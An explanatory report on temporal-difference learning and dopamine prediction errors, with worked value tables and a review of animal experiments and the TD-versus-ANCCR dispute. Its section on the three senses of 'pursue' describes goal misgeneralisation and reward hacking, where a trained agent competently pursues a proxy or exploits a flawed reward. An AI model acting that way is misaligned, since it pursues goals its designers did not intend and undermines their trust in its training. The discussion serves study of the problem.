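# Does an agent trained by temporal-difference learning pursue reward or the cues that predict it? Dopamine and goal misgeneralisation

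## Reward, value, prediction error and what it means to pursue something

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict reward from experience. The learner makes a prediction, takes a step, makes a new prediction, and shifts the old one part of the way towards the new one. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced TD learning to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, and programmers have since used it to build strong backgammon and Go programs. Neuroscientists took it up in the 1990s because the error that drives it looks much like the firing of certain midbrain neurons that release dopamine.

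A monkey hears a tone and gets a drop of fruit juice about a second later. At first, its dopamine neurons fire a short burst when the juice arrives. After some days of training, they burst at the tone and no longer at the juice, though the monkey still drinks it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described this change for both sights and sounds that come before juice. In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

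Has the tone become what the monkey wants? If it has, a program that learns by the same method might also come to pursue the signs of its reward, and keep pursuing them where no reward follows. The question is harder than it looks, largely because we often blur the meanings of "reward", "value" and "want" in ordinary speech, and they are distinct in the theory.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

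The agent is whatever does the learning and acting. At each time step it is in some state, which is its situation as described by the information it has, and it takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy can be a lookup table, so it need not involve deliberation.

Reward is the number that the training process gives the learner at each step. In work with animals, the word means the food or drink itself. A programmer sets the number in code, whereas a drop of juice has no assigned number and, as Schultz and colleagues point out, an animal can value the same thing differently depending on its internal state when it encounters it.

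A sensible agent should care about more than the next reward, so the theory adds up everything still to come. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

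The value of a state, written V(s), is the learner's estimate of the return it will get from that state onward if it keeps following its current policy. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because of what usually follows it. The tone, for example, delivers no juice, but its value is high once the monkey has learned that juice follows. This value is a prediction about reward, and nothing in the definition makes the tone good for its own sake.

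### The prediction error

One way to learn values would be to wait for the end of each trial, add up the rewards, and correct every estimate made along the way. Schultz and colleagues note the difficulty with this: an animal would have to remember, until its last reward was in, which of its predictions needed changing. TD learning gets by with a substitute that is available one step later, the TD error:

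δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The state s is the one the agent has just left, and s′ is the one it has just entered. The reward it received on the way is r. The sum r + γV(s′) is therefore a second estimate of what s was worth, made with one more step of experience, and δ (delta) is the gap between this estimate and the old one. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than predicted, and a negative δ that they have turned out worse. The learner then corrects the old estimate:

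V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right", and α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of δ is added to the old value. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, the step brings no reward, and the new state's value is 0.8. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22. If α is 0.1, the value of the old state rises from 0.5 to 0.522.

Moving one estimate towards another estimate, rather than towards the full observed return, is called bootstrapping. At least in simple cases, the actual reward r enters at every step and keeps errors in the estimates from compounding. When the policy stays fixed, each state has its own entry in a table, and the corrections are small enough, the estimates provably settle on the correct expected returns.

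If a drop of juice counts as 1 and nothing follows it, V(s′) is 0 and the formula gives the monkey's three cases. When the monkey does not expect the drop, V(s) is 0 and δ is 1. When it fully expects the drop, V(s) is 1 and δ is 1 + 0 − 1, which is 0. When it fully expects the drop and gets nothing, δ is −1. After training, the tone itself brings no reward, so r is 0, but the agent moves from a state of low value to one of high value, so δ is positive. The error takes many repetitions to move from the juice to the tone.

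Psychologists had reason to think that errors drive learning well before anyone compared δ with dopamine. In Pavlovian conditioning, food follows a cue whatever the animal does; in instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the food depends on the animal's action. In the older vocabulary, the food is an unconditioned stimulus, and the cue becomes a conditioned stimulus once the animal has learned about it. The key evidence is blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered. A rat first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. When the two cues are later tested separately, the rat behaves as if it expects food after the light but not after the sound. The sound had come before food every time, so pairing alone is not enough to produce learning. On the error account, the rat learned nothing about the sound because the light already predicted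 the food, so δ was zero.

An agent also has to turn its predictions into behaviour. Many designs split the learner into a critic, which estimates values and computes δ, and an actor, which chooses actions. Both learn from δ. The critic uses it to correct V(s), while the actor makes the action it has just taken more probable in that state after a positive δ and less probable after a negative one. This helps when the consequences of an action are delayed. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn many steps before it reaches the dead end, but if the critic has learned the value of each junction, the value drops at the turn itself, and the negative δ makes that turn less probable. The actor receives the reward r only as a term in δ.

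### The dopamine hypothesis

The dopamine hypothesis holds that brief bursts and dips in the firing of dopamine neurons resemble the prediction error δ. A better-than-predicted reward brings a burst, a fully predicted reward brings no change, and a worse-than-predicted reward brings a dip. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010), about 75 to 80 per cent of these neurons respond to unpredicted food or drink, starting within a tenth of a second and finishing in under a fifth. If the bursts represented reward itself, they should continue for as long as a monkey keeps receiving juice, but they fade as it learns to expect the juice. An older idea, which linked dopamine to pleasure, has the same problem, since the juice presumably tastes no worse once the monkey expects it. Even in principle, the resemblance to δ is limited, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative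 rate. The resting rate therefore has to represent zero, which leaves less room for a dip below it than for a burst above. The hypothesis also covers only the fast signal, and dopamine levels change more slowly with movement, arousal and risk as well.

A burst at the tone is thus evidence about where the learning signal occurs. Which states have high value is a separate question. In the trained monkey, value is high from the tone until the juice, while δ is positive at the tone and near zero afterwards. What the monkey acts to obtain is a third question. In the task with the light, the trained animal reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, as an animal pursuing juice would.

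### Three senses of "pursue"

In the weakest sense, an agent pursues a cue when learned values that depend on the cue guide its choices. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature that shows how little this requires. It moves around an arena of coloured blocks, where blue blocks hold the most reward, green less and red the least. Three units register how much of each colour is in view, and each has one adjustable weight. After training, the weights rank the colours in the same order as the rewards. When the creature turns its gaze towards a blue block, its prediction rises, δ is positive, and a simple rule (go where δ is positive) would take it there. It therefore pursues blue in this sense, but blue is also where most of the reward is, and any TD learner that works at all will pursue cues in this way. To establish that an agent does so, a researcher only has to change the learned values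 and see whether its choices change with them.

A stronger claim is that the agent takes the cue in place of the reward, or works for the cue when no reward will follow. Suppose someone emptied the blue blocks, filled the red ones, and switched off the creature's learning. It would keep heading for blue. We could describe it as having wanted blue all along, or as wanting reward but having outdated information about where to find it, and a single visit to an empty block fits both descriptions. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from situations where the agent can have either the cue or the reward and takes the cue, or where it has ample chance to learn that the cue no longer leads to reward and keeps working for the cue.

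In AI research, a proxy is something that correlates with reward during training but may stop doing so later. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it had a goal other than the one it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and concluded that training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. Competence is essential to the definition, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent fails to act competently in new situations.

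The literature on reward hacking uses the word "proxy" to mean something else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the proxy as a reward function that differs from the true one, so that the agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward function. The fault there is in the reward the agent learns from. In goal misgeneralisation, that reward may be exactly what the designers intended, but the agent still learns to pursue something that merely accompanied it.

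Finally, an agent might represent the reward signal itself, either the number or the process that issues it, and act to get it. The simulated creature cannot do this, because r changes its weights for three colours but nothing in the creature represents r. An agent can therefore learn all its skills from reward, and be very good at collecting it, without representing reward at all, so high scores are no evidence of reward-seeking in this sense. A better test would be to change which outcomes the reward process rewards, tell the agent, and see whether its behaviour changes before any further training can alter it.

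Experiments in which animals work for dopamine stimulation do not establish that they pursue the error signal itself. Rats press levers to send current into brain sites associated with dopamine, often in preference to food and sex, and monkeys choose options that come with direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, takes such results to mean that agents try to acquire the error signal, and that this draws them on to ever better rewards. However, an actor and critic would produce the same lever-pressing without representing the signal anywhere. If the current acts as a positive δ, it makes the preceding action more probable, and the animal presses again.

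There is also some algebra that makes "seeking errors" hard to tell from "seeking reward". Add up the TD errors over a trial, discounting each as one would a reward, and the intermediate values cancel:

δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + … = G − V(s₀)

The right-hand side is the return minus the value of the starting state. As long as the values stay fixed, V(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next, so the actions that give the largest total error also give the largest return. Maximising error and maximising return differ only when the values are changing. An agent that pursues positive errors would then have some reason to keep its predictions low, or to prefer small surprises to a large and certain reward. Schultz considers small, risky rewards and replies that cues for larger, safe ones would still evoke larger bursts, which seems right for that case. He also allows that errors do not explain all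 motivation, writing that he will always go for a good piece of chocolate, even when it is no better than predicted.

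## Why the prediction error moves to the earliest reliable cue

Suppose a tone sounds, two moments pass, and a drop of juice arrives. We can model this as a chain of three states: the cue state, a first waiting state and a second waiting state. Leaving the second waiting state brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Let γ be 1, so that delay does not reduce value, let α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. On each trial the TD learner passes through the states in order and updates each one's value as it leaves.

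On the first trial, the early steps lead from one state worth 0 to another and bring no reward, so δ is 0 and no values change. On the last step, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the second waiting state to 0.5. The cue state is still worth 0, even though juice followed the tone. On the second trial, the step from the first waiting state, worth 0, to the second, worth 0.5, produces an error of 0.5 before any juice arrives. The juice then produces an error of 0.5, down from 1. The cue state first gains value on the third trial, and the onset of the tone first produces an error on the fourth.

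The errors during each trial, and the values at the end of it, are as follows (to three decimals):

| Trial | δ at cue onset | δ entering first wait | δ entering second wait | δ at reward | V, cue state | V, first wait | V, second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
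| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| At convergence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the learner raises a state's value by αδ, the error on leaving that state shrinks by αδ on the next trial, and the error on entering it grows by the same amount. With α at 0.5, half of the error at each waiting moment stays where it is and the other half moves one step earlier. The errors on every trial add up to 1, which is the return minus the value before the tone.

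The error stops moving back at the onset of the tone because it could go further only if the moment before the tone gained value, and in this chain that moment's value is fixed at 0. In a less artificial setting, whether its value stayed low would depend on what usually came next.

### What makes a cue the earliest reliable one

Before the tone, the animal sits in a quiet room. Suppose the tone has a 1 in 100 chance of sounding at each step, and γ is 0.9. If we ignore the juice of later trials, the value of the quiet state settles at about 8 per cent of the cue state's value. The tone then produces a large positive error whenever it sounds, and each step without it produces a tiny negative one. These errors balance on average, so the quiet state's value stops rising.

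Without discounting (γ = 1), the quiet state before a tone that is certain to sound eventually would end up worth as much as the tone. The worked chain avoids this only by fixing the quiet state's value at 0. In the simulations of Schultz and colleagues, the prediction before the first cue is also always 0, because their model has a separate adjustable weight for each moment after a cue begins and none for the moments before the first cue.

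"Earliest" therefore means that nothing before the cue predicts it. If the experimenter always sounded the tone ten seconds after the last drop of juice, and the animal could time ten seconds, the tone would no longer surprise it. In an endless loop where the tone and juice always arrived on schedule, a learner with γ below 1 would eventually have no prediction errors, even though it still received juice on every round.

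When an experimenter adds a light before the tone, the error moves again, this time to the light. Suppose the learner already values the tone state at 1, and the light state starts at 0. On the first trial with the light, the onset of the tone still produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial the errors are 0.5 at the light and 0.5 at the tone, and on the third they are 0.75 and 0.25. The error at the juice is 0 throughout, so the light gains its value entirely from the learner's estimate for the tone.

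Schultz and colleagues simulated a learner that receives two cues from the start of training, at time steps 10 and 20, and a reward at step 60. By the end of training, the prediction error occurs entirely at step 10. The learner predicts the time of the reward well before this shift is complete. If the reward is omitted on a trial partway through training, a large negative error occurs at step 60. The model also predicts that dopamine firing will dip if the second cue fails to appear after training, because part of the reward prediction depends on that cue's own weights and the expected reward falls without it.

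A new cue can gain value even when no reward follows it. In second-order conditioning, an animal learns that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents a light followed by the tone, without food. The animal comes to respond to the light, even though food has never followed it. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains this by the term γV(s′), which is positive when the tone arrives even though r is 0. The effect fades with repetition because the tone loses its own value. If the tone is a single state worth 1 and α is 0.5, the light is worth 0.5 after the first and second such trials, but 0.375 after the third. After many of these pairings, animals come to treat the light as a sign that food will not arrive.

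A cue's reliability limits how much of the error moves to it. If juice follows the tone on half of the trials, the correct value of every state in the chain is 0.5, so the tone produces an error of 0.5. Juice then produces an error of 1 − 0.5, or +0.5, and its absence produces 0 − 0.5, or −0.5. In general, for a reward of 1 with probability p, the error at the cue is p, and the error at the outcome is 1 − p or −p, which averages to zero. The same reasoning applies when one cue predicts another. If the tone follows a light only half the time, and juice always follows the tone, half of the error moves to the light. The other half stays at the moment when the tone either sounds or doesn't.

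With uncertain rewards and a fixed α, the values keep fluctuating. A last waiting state worth 0.5 moves to 0.75 after a rewarded trial and to 0.25 after an unrewarded one, and this change produces an error one step earlier on the next trial. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, simulated this case and followed single errors as they moved back, trial by trial, from the time of the reward to the cue. On any one trial, the waiting period contains small positive and negative errors, which cancel over many trials. When reward is certain, errors move back only at the start of training, so experimenters can easily miss the movement.

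Some prediction error also remains when the timing of the reward is uncertain. If γ is below 1, juice that comes sooner than average is worth slightly more than the learner predicted, even when the cue makes the juice certain. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, point out that an animal's own behaviour can cause such errors, because the critic may lack information about when the actor will act, and timing is imprecise in both.

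### Where the error is and where the value is

At convergence, the prediction error at the juice is 0 and the value of every state leading up to it is 1. The juice is now fully predicted, but its reward is as large as it was on the first trial.

The learned values still depend on the juice, and they fall if it is withheld. On the first trial without juice, δ is −1 at the time the juice usually arrives, and the value of the second waiting state falls to 0.5. The loss then moves back through the chain as the gain did. After three trials without juice, the cue state is still worth 0.875, while the first waiting state is worth 0.5 and the second 0.125. The cue state takes two more trials to fall to 0.5. The tone keeps a high value for a while after it stops predicting juice, but only because the correction takes several trials to reach it. If learning continues, its value goes to 0.

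The prediction error can move to the tone without the tone becoming the most valuable state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, the values converge to 0.81 for the cue state, 0.9 for the first waiting state and 1 for the second. The only remaining error occurs on entering the cue state, which has the lowest value of the three.

In a recording, a neuron that tracked value would fire faster and faster until the juice came, whereas one that tracked prediction error would burst once, at the tone. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), dopamine release does sometimes climb as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and researchers still disagree about whether this reflects value, motivation or error.

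The calculation so far does not cover how a high value for the cue affects action. It involves no choices, because the learner passes through the same states whatever it predicts.

### Why the error travels

The error passes through the waiting states because of bootstrapping. On the first trial, only the second waiting state gains value, because the reward comes right after it. Every other state's value is updated from the estimate for the next state, so it can't rise until that estimate has risen. In a chain of 100 states, the first would gain no value until the hundredth trial.

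Monte Carlo learning does not use these intermediate estimates. The learner waits until the trial is over, then moves each value towards the full return. In the chain of three, every state was followed by a return of 1, so all three values rise together, to 0.5 after the first trial, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. A Monte Carlo learner does not need δ, but we can still calculate it from these values. At the onset of the tone, δ is 0, then 0.5, then 0.75 on successive trials. At the juice it is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. In between it is always 0, because neighbouring states have equal values, so the error grows at the tone and shrinks at the juice without moving through the states between them.

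Temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning arrive at the same values. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point about a model that estimates at each moment how likely a robot is to complete its task. The full outcome and the ideal one-step target have the same average but vary around it by different amounts. The error's movement to earlier cues therefore reflects how a learner reached its values and adds nothing to the values themselves. Anyone who argues that an agent will come to care about ever earlier cues because its error moves to them would have to explain why a Monte Carlo learner, which ends with the same values, should care about anything different.

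Monte Carlo learning looks better in the worked chain because nothing there is random. After three trials, it values the cue state at 0.875, against 0.125 for one-step TD. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the trade-off when rewards and transitions are random. A full return adds up every random reward, so it is correct on average but varies a great deal from trial to trial. A one-step target contains only one random reward and one random transition, so it varies less, but it is biased for as long as the next state's estimate is wrong. Richard Sutton showed in 1988 that TD settled faster and with less data for an agent that wanders at random along a row of five states. TD can also learn from tasks that never end, where a full return never becomes available.

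Eligibility traces allow a learner to combine the two methods. Each state has a trace, a number that records how recently the learner was there. The trace goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state, and at every later step the learner multiplies it by γλ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When an error occurs, the learner corrects every state at once, in proportion to its trace:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

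Here e(s) is the trace of state s. With λ at 0, only the state just left has a trace, and the method is the one-step TD used in the worked chain. With λ at 1 and no discounting, every state in the trial keeps a full trace, and the method matches Monte Carlo learning. With λ at 0.5, the first drop of juice raises the value of the second waiting state by 0.5, the first waiting state by 0.25 and the cue state by 0.125, so the tone gains value on the first trial.

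There is an equivalent description in terms of targets, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives alongside the traces. An n-step return counts the actual rewards for n steps and then adds the estimated value of the state reached. The λ-return is a weighted average of all of these, in which each longer return counts λ times as much as the one before:

G^λ = (1 − λ)(G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …)

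When λ is 0.5, the target for the cue state is the sum of half the one-step return, a quarter of the two-step return, and a quarter of the full return. On the first trial, all the value estimates are 0 and the full return is 1, so the target is 0.25. With α at 0.5, the cue state's value rises by 0.125, the same increase that the eligibility traces gave.

The errors on the third trial show what λ does to the movement:

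| λ | δ at cue onset | δ entering first wait | δ entering second wait | δ at reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step TD) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (Monte Carlo) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The response to the reward fades at the same speed in all three cases, but the cases differ in how much of the error passes through the waiting period on its way to the cue. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues looked for a travelling error in mice and also simulated such learners in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020). Their Monte Carlo model produced no shift, and their model with eligibility traces produced a small bump that moved backwards.

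The movement also depends on how the learner divides up time. Suppose it cannot tell the three states apart and has a single value for "the tone has sounded and no juice has come yet". Steps within the waiting period then lead from that state to itself, which gives no error when γ is 1, and the error goes straight from the juice to the tone even with λ at 0. Niv and colleagues note that the travelling error appears when a separate unit marks each moment, and disappears when the representation of the cue spans the whole delay. However, a learner with a single value cannot register that the juice is late, because it cannot tell one waiting moment from the next. The alternative, a separate feature for each moment after a cue, is called a complete serial compound. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, adopts it for its simplicity but notes that later work had questioned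 whether it was adequate.

Current deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks compute the values and the policy, often uses targets between the two extremes. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one-step targets as often heavily biased and slow to assign credit, and gives the λ-return as the alternative. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training method, the actor learns from the λ-return minus the current value estimate. Programmers commonly set λ near 0.95, which would leave almost no error in the waiting period of the worked chain. A clear wave of error moving back from reward to cue is therefore characteristic of TD learners with a small λ and short time steps. If dopamine neurons showed no such wave, that would be evidence against this kind of learner as a model of the brain, but the neurons could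 still signal a prediction error.

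## Whether dopamine neurons show this movement

The statement that the dopamine response "moves" from the reward to the cue can mean just that the response to juice fades while a response to the tone appears, which this report calls transfer. A stronger claim is that the response travels, passing through the moments between tone and juice as the error does in a one-step TD learner. A further claim is that the burst at the tone acts as a teaching signal, as δ does, so that the animal learns about whatever came before the tone. Each claim needs its own evidence, because neurons could transfer their response without any travel, and the new response might not produce any learning.

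### Transfer from reward to cue

Transfer has the most support. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described it for lights and sounds in their 1997 paper. Schultz's 2010 review adds touch, and notes that it makes no difference whether the monkey has to respond with its arm, mouth or eyes. The response to the cue also varies as a TD error would. It grows with the amount of juice and with its probability, and it is about the same for cues with equal expected value, such as one that always announces a small drop and one that announces a drop twice the size half the time.

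*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a closer numerical match between dopamine responses and TD errors. Monkeys worked through a sequence of steps in which reward became more likely towards the end, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The dopamine responses rose and fell with the corresponding TD error.

Dopamine release changes in a similar way. In an example from Lloyd and Dayan, release in the nucleus accumbens rises at the reward before training and at the cue afterwards. The nucleus accumbens is in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a large, deep brain structure that receives axons from many dopamine neurons.

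Transfer is often incomplete. Amo and colleagues found that the dopamine response to water shrank as mice were trained but usually did not disappear. They attributed the remaining response to the delay before the water, which makes its exact timing hard to predict. A TD learner with an imprecise clock would also keep some prediction error when the water arrived.

Whether the dopamine response moves from reward to cue also depends on where in the brain it is recorded. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, recorded from dopamine axons in several parts of the mouse striatum. In the ventral part, a new odour evoked no response until it had come before water. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, a new odour evoked a strong response at first, which then weakened. Unpleasant and neutral events evoked responses there too. Some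 rats also learn what a cue means without the response moving to the cue.

### Travel through the delay

The same mouse study fits poorly with the claim that the response moves back from the reward to the cue. The mice were new to the task, and water came two seconds after the start of the odour. In the ventral striatum, the response to water fell within a single session, but the response to the odour took weeks to grow. The lag alone is consistent with the worked chain, where the error at the juice also fades before the error at the tone has fully grown. But in the chain the rest of the error is then in the waiting states, and the mice showed no clear response moving back through the delay.

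Amo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, suspected its method because the protein that lit up when the axons were active was slow relative to a two-second delay. They therefore lengthened the delay and used a fluorescent sensor for dopamine itself. Early in training, the signal before the water was strongest late in the delay, and after training it was strongest just after the odour began. While the mice were learning, the peak moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial, or one second in about 250 trials. It moved earlier in every mouse.

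Mice lick in anticipation of water, and movement can contaminate this kind of recording. But the first lick came on average about 0.4 seconds after the dopamine peak, and its timing did not shift consistently with training. The researchers also recorded a red fluorescent protein in some animals to control for artefacts, and its peaks did not shift either.

They then tested mice with more than twelve days of training. When an odour that had previously predicted nothing came before water, the dopamine peak again moved back, faster than in the untrained mice. It also moved back when the odour had previously come before an unpleasant puff of air. With a new odour, the trained mice responded at its onset almost from the start, presumably because they generalised from other odours. Only a second, later peak moved back. Most earlier experiments had used new cues in trained animals, which may be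 one reason they did not detect the shift.

Slow sensors could smear one response into another and make it look as if the response had moved. Amo and colleagues checked this by passing simulated errors through a filter as slow as their measurements. The filter made the small moving bump in a TD learner's errors easier to see, but it did not create one in a Monte Carlo learner's. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reported the shift in the activity of dopamine cells as well as in dopamine release.

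A drifting peak is still weaker evidence of movement than a bump that can be followed from moment to moment. If a late response shrinks while an early one grows, and both vary from trial to trial, the early response will be the larger one on more and more trials. The average peak time then gets earlier even though neither response has moved. The strong late signal at the start of training fits both this explanation and a travelling error.

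Recordings from monkeys provide some indirect evidence. When reward is uncertain, dopamine firing averaged over many trials climbs during the delay. The experimenters who found this took it as a signal of uncertainty, but Niv and colleagues attribute it to prediction errors that move earlier in the delay from trial to trial. Positive and negative errors don't cancel in the average because the neurons' resting rate is low, so their firing can fall much less than it can rise. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* puts that rate at four or five spikes a second.

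In rats running a maze, something like this movement occurs across space. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports that dopamine rose as rats ran towards a reward port, in proportion to the value of each place. After the rewards changed, new values spread progressively backwards along the paths the rats had taken, as they would in TD learning. Values also changed elsewhere in the maze, which the researchers attribute to inference from an internal model, so this step-by-step spread may not be the only way values change.

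### Whether the cue response teaches

If the burst at a cue works like δ, blocking it should stop the animal from learning about anything that comes before the cue. Second-order conditioning is a clean test of this because the only positive error in its later stage comes from the cue itself. Maes and colleagues ran this test in 2020 using optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* discusses the experiment at length.

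Sixteen rats first learned that a visual cue came before food. The researchers then played one of two new sounds before the visual cue and gave no food. With one sound, a laser silenced the dopamine neurons around the onset of the visual cue. With the other, the same laser pulse came between trials, where it should not interfere with learning. When the rats later heard each sound alone, they spent less time at the food port after the sound that had been paired with silencing at the visual cue. The difference was modest, but a second group of rats also showed it.

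This result could also mean that the burst carries the prediction of food, since without a prediction there would be no error to learn from. A blocking experiment in the same rats tested this possibility. The rats received the visual cue together with a new sound, followed by food, and the neurons were again silenced as the visual cue began. If the burst carried the prediction, silencing it should have made the food surprising, and the rats should have learned about the sound. They learned no more about it than about a sound presented without silencing. The burst therefore seems to work as an error signal, at least in this task.

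It is less clear what animals learn from this kind of error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which a laser activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events went together. The rats associated the cues that came before these artificial bursts with the particular events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding. The cues did not gain value. Dopamine may therefore help an animal learn which events follow which, information that V(s) does not contain.

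*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* uses TD simulations of earlier experiments to argue that the burst may also affect behaviour immediately. In one of these experiments, a laser excited dopamine neurons in mice at the start of a cue. The mice licked a great deal if the cue came before reward and little if it did not, so the extra dopamine was not enough to cause licking by itself. On this view, how strongly an animal responds to a cue depends on both the cue's learned value and the burst, so the response is an imperfect measure of what the animal has learned.

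### Learning backwards from the reward

The most developed rival to TD is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a model from Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that when a reward arrives, an animal learns by searching its memory for what came before and checking whether the tone preceded rewards more often than chance would explain.

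Suppose that in one hour a tone sounds 60 times and juice arrives 6 times, always just after a tone. Looking back from the juice, the probability of a tone is 1. Looking forward from the tone, the probability of juice is only 0.1. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(juice | tone) = P(tone | juice) × P(juice) / P(tone) = 1 × 6/60 = 0.1

In ANCCR, the animal stores the backward probability and uses the rule to work out the forward one, which guides its behaviour. Once the evidence that the tone causes juice is strong enough, the tone becomes an event whose own causes are worth finding. Dopamine signals such events, so dopamine neurons start responding to the tone. The model does not divide the delay into separate moments, so no signal moves back through it from the juice to the tone.

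Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests for which they expected the two theories to make different predictions. In the simplest test, untrained mice received drops of sugar solution at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting. In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a tone, and the dopamine response to the tone persisted well after the mice stopped licking in response to it. ANCCR predicts this persistence because the backward probability changes only when a reward arrives.

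They also looked for this movement with three seconds between the start of the tone and the sugar. The response at the tone grew, but they found no bump moving back towards it. With two cues in sequence before the sugar, one-step TD predicts that the response to the later cue will develop first, but the two responses grew together and separated only later.

The two-cue result is stronger evidence against one-step TD than against TD in general. In an example with two cue states followed by a reward of 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, one-step TD (λ = 0) produces second-trial errors of 0 at the earlier cue and 0.5 at the later one. With λ = 0.5, both errors are 0.25 on the second trial, and on the third they are 0.5 at the earlier cue and 0.25 at the later one. A learner with eligibility traces can therefore show the pattern that Jeong and colleagues observed.

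In their last test, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the later cue until the reward. All the mice still learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the earlier cue, whereas in the researchers' TD simulations, such strong suppression prevented any learning of the behaviour. This result is compatible with that of Maes and colleagues, whose rats received no food after the two cues, so silencing the neurons removed the only event that could have driven learning. The mice still received sugar on every trial. ANCCR is consistent with both results, because it holds that the dopamine burst at a cue prompts the animal to learn what causes that cue. The finding that cue bursts drive learning therefore does not favour TD over ANCCR.

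### The dispute over extra rewards

ANCCR and TD learners react differently to rewards that arrive without the cue. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice on trials in which water followed an odour 75 per cent of the time. Other trials were blank, with neither odour nor water. For one group, the researchers then delivered water without warning on three quarters of the formerly blank trials. A second group received the same extra water, but a different odour preceded it.

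In both groups, the original odour now precedes half of all water deliveries, so the groups are alike when judged by what came before the water. But licking after the original odour declined when the extra water came without a cue, and held steady when a different odour preceded it. The dopamine response to the original odour fell sharply in the group given uncued water and only a little in the other.

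TD can explain the fall in the first group if the interval between trials has its own value. The error at the odour is γV(odour) − V(interval), and unannounced water makes the interval more valuable, so the error shrinks. Not every TD model predicts the results in both groups. A model with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, and one that times the whole interval perfectly predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues therefore needed a suitable set of states, which leaves them open to a complaint Jeong and colleagues had already made, that one can make TD fit almost any result by choosing its states afterwards. Qian and colleagues' best answer is that a recurrent neural network (one that carries information forward from moment to moment) developed similar states by itself when they trained it with TD errors.

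The San Francisco laboratory replied in January 2026 with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the mice generalised between the two odours. If an animal partly treats them as one cue, announced water still follows "the cue" every time, which protects the original association. As evidence, the paper notes that Qian's mice learned about the second odour quickly. The suggestion is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR after the result was known, just as the choice of states does for TD. The paper acknowledges that neither kind of model naturally accounts for such generalisation.

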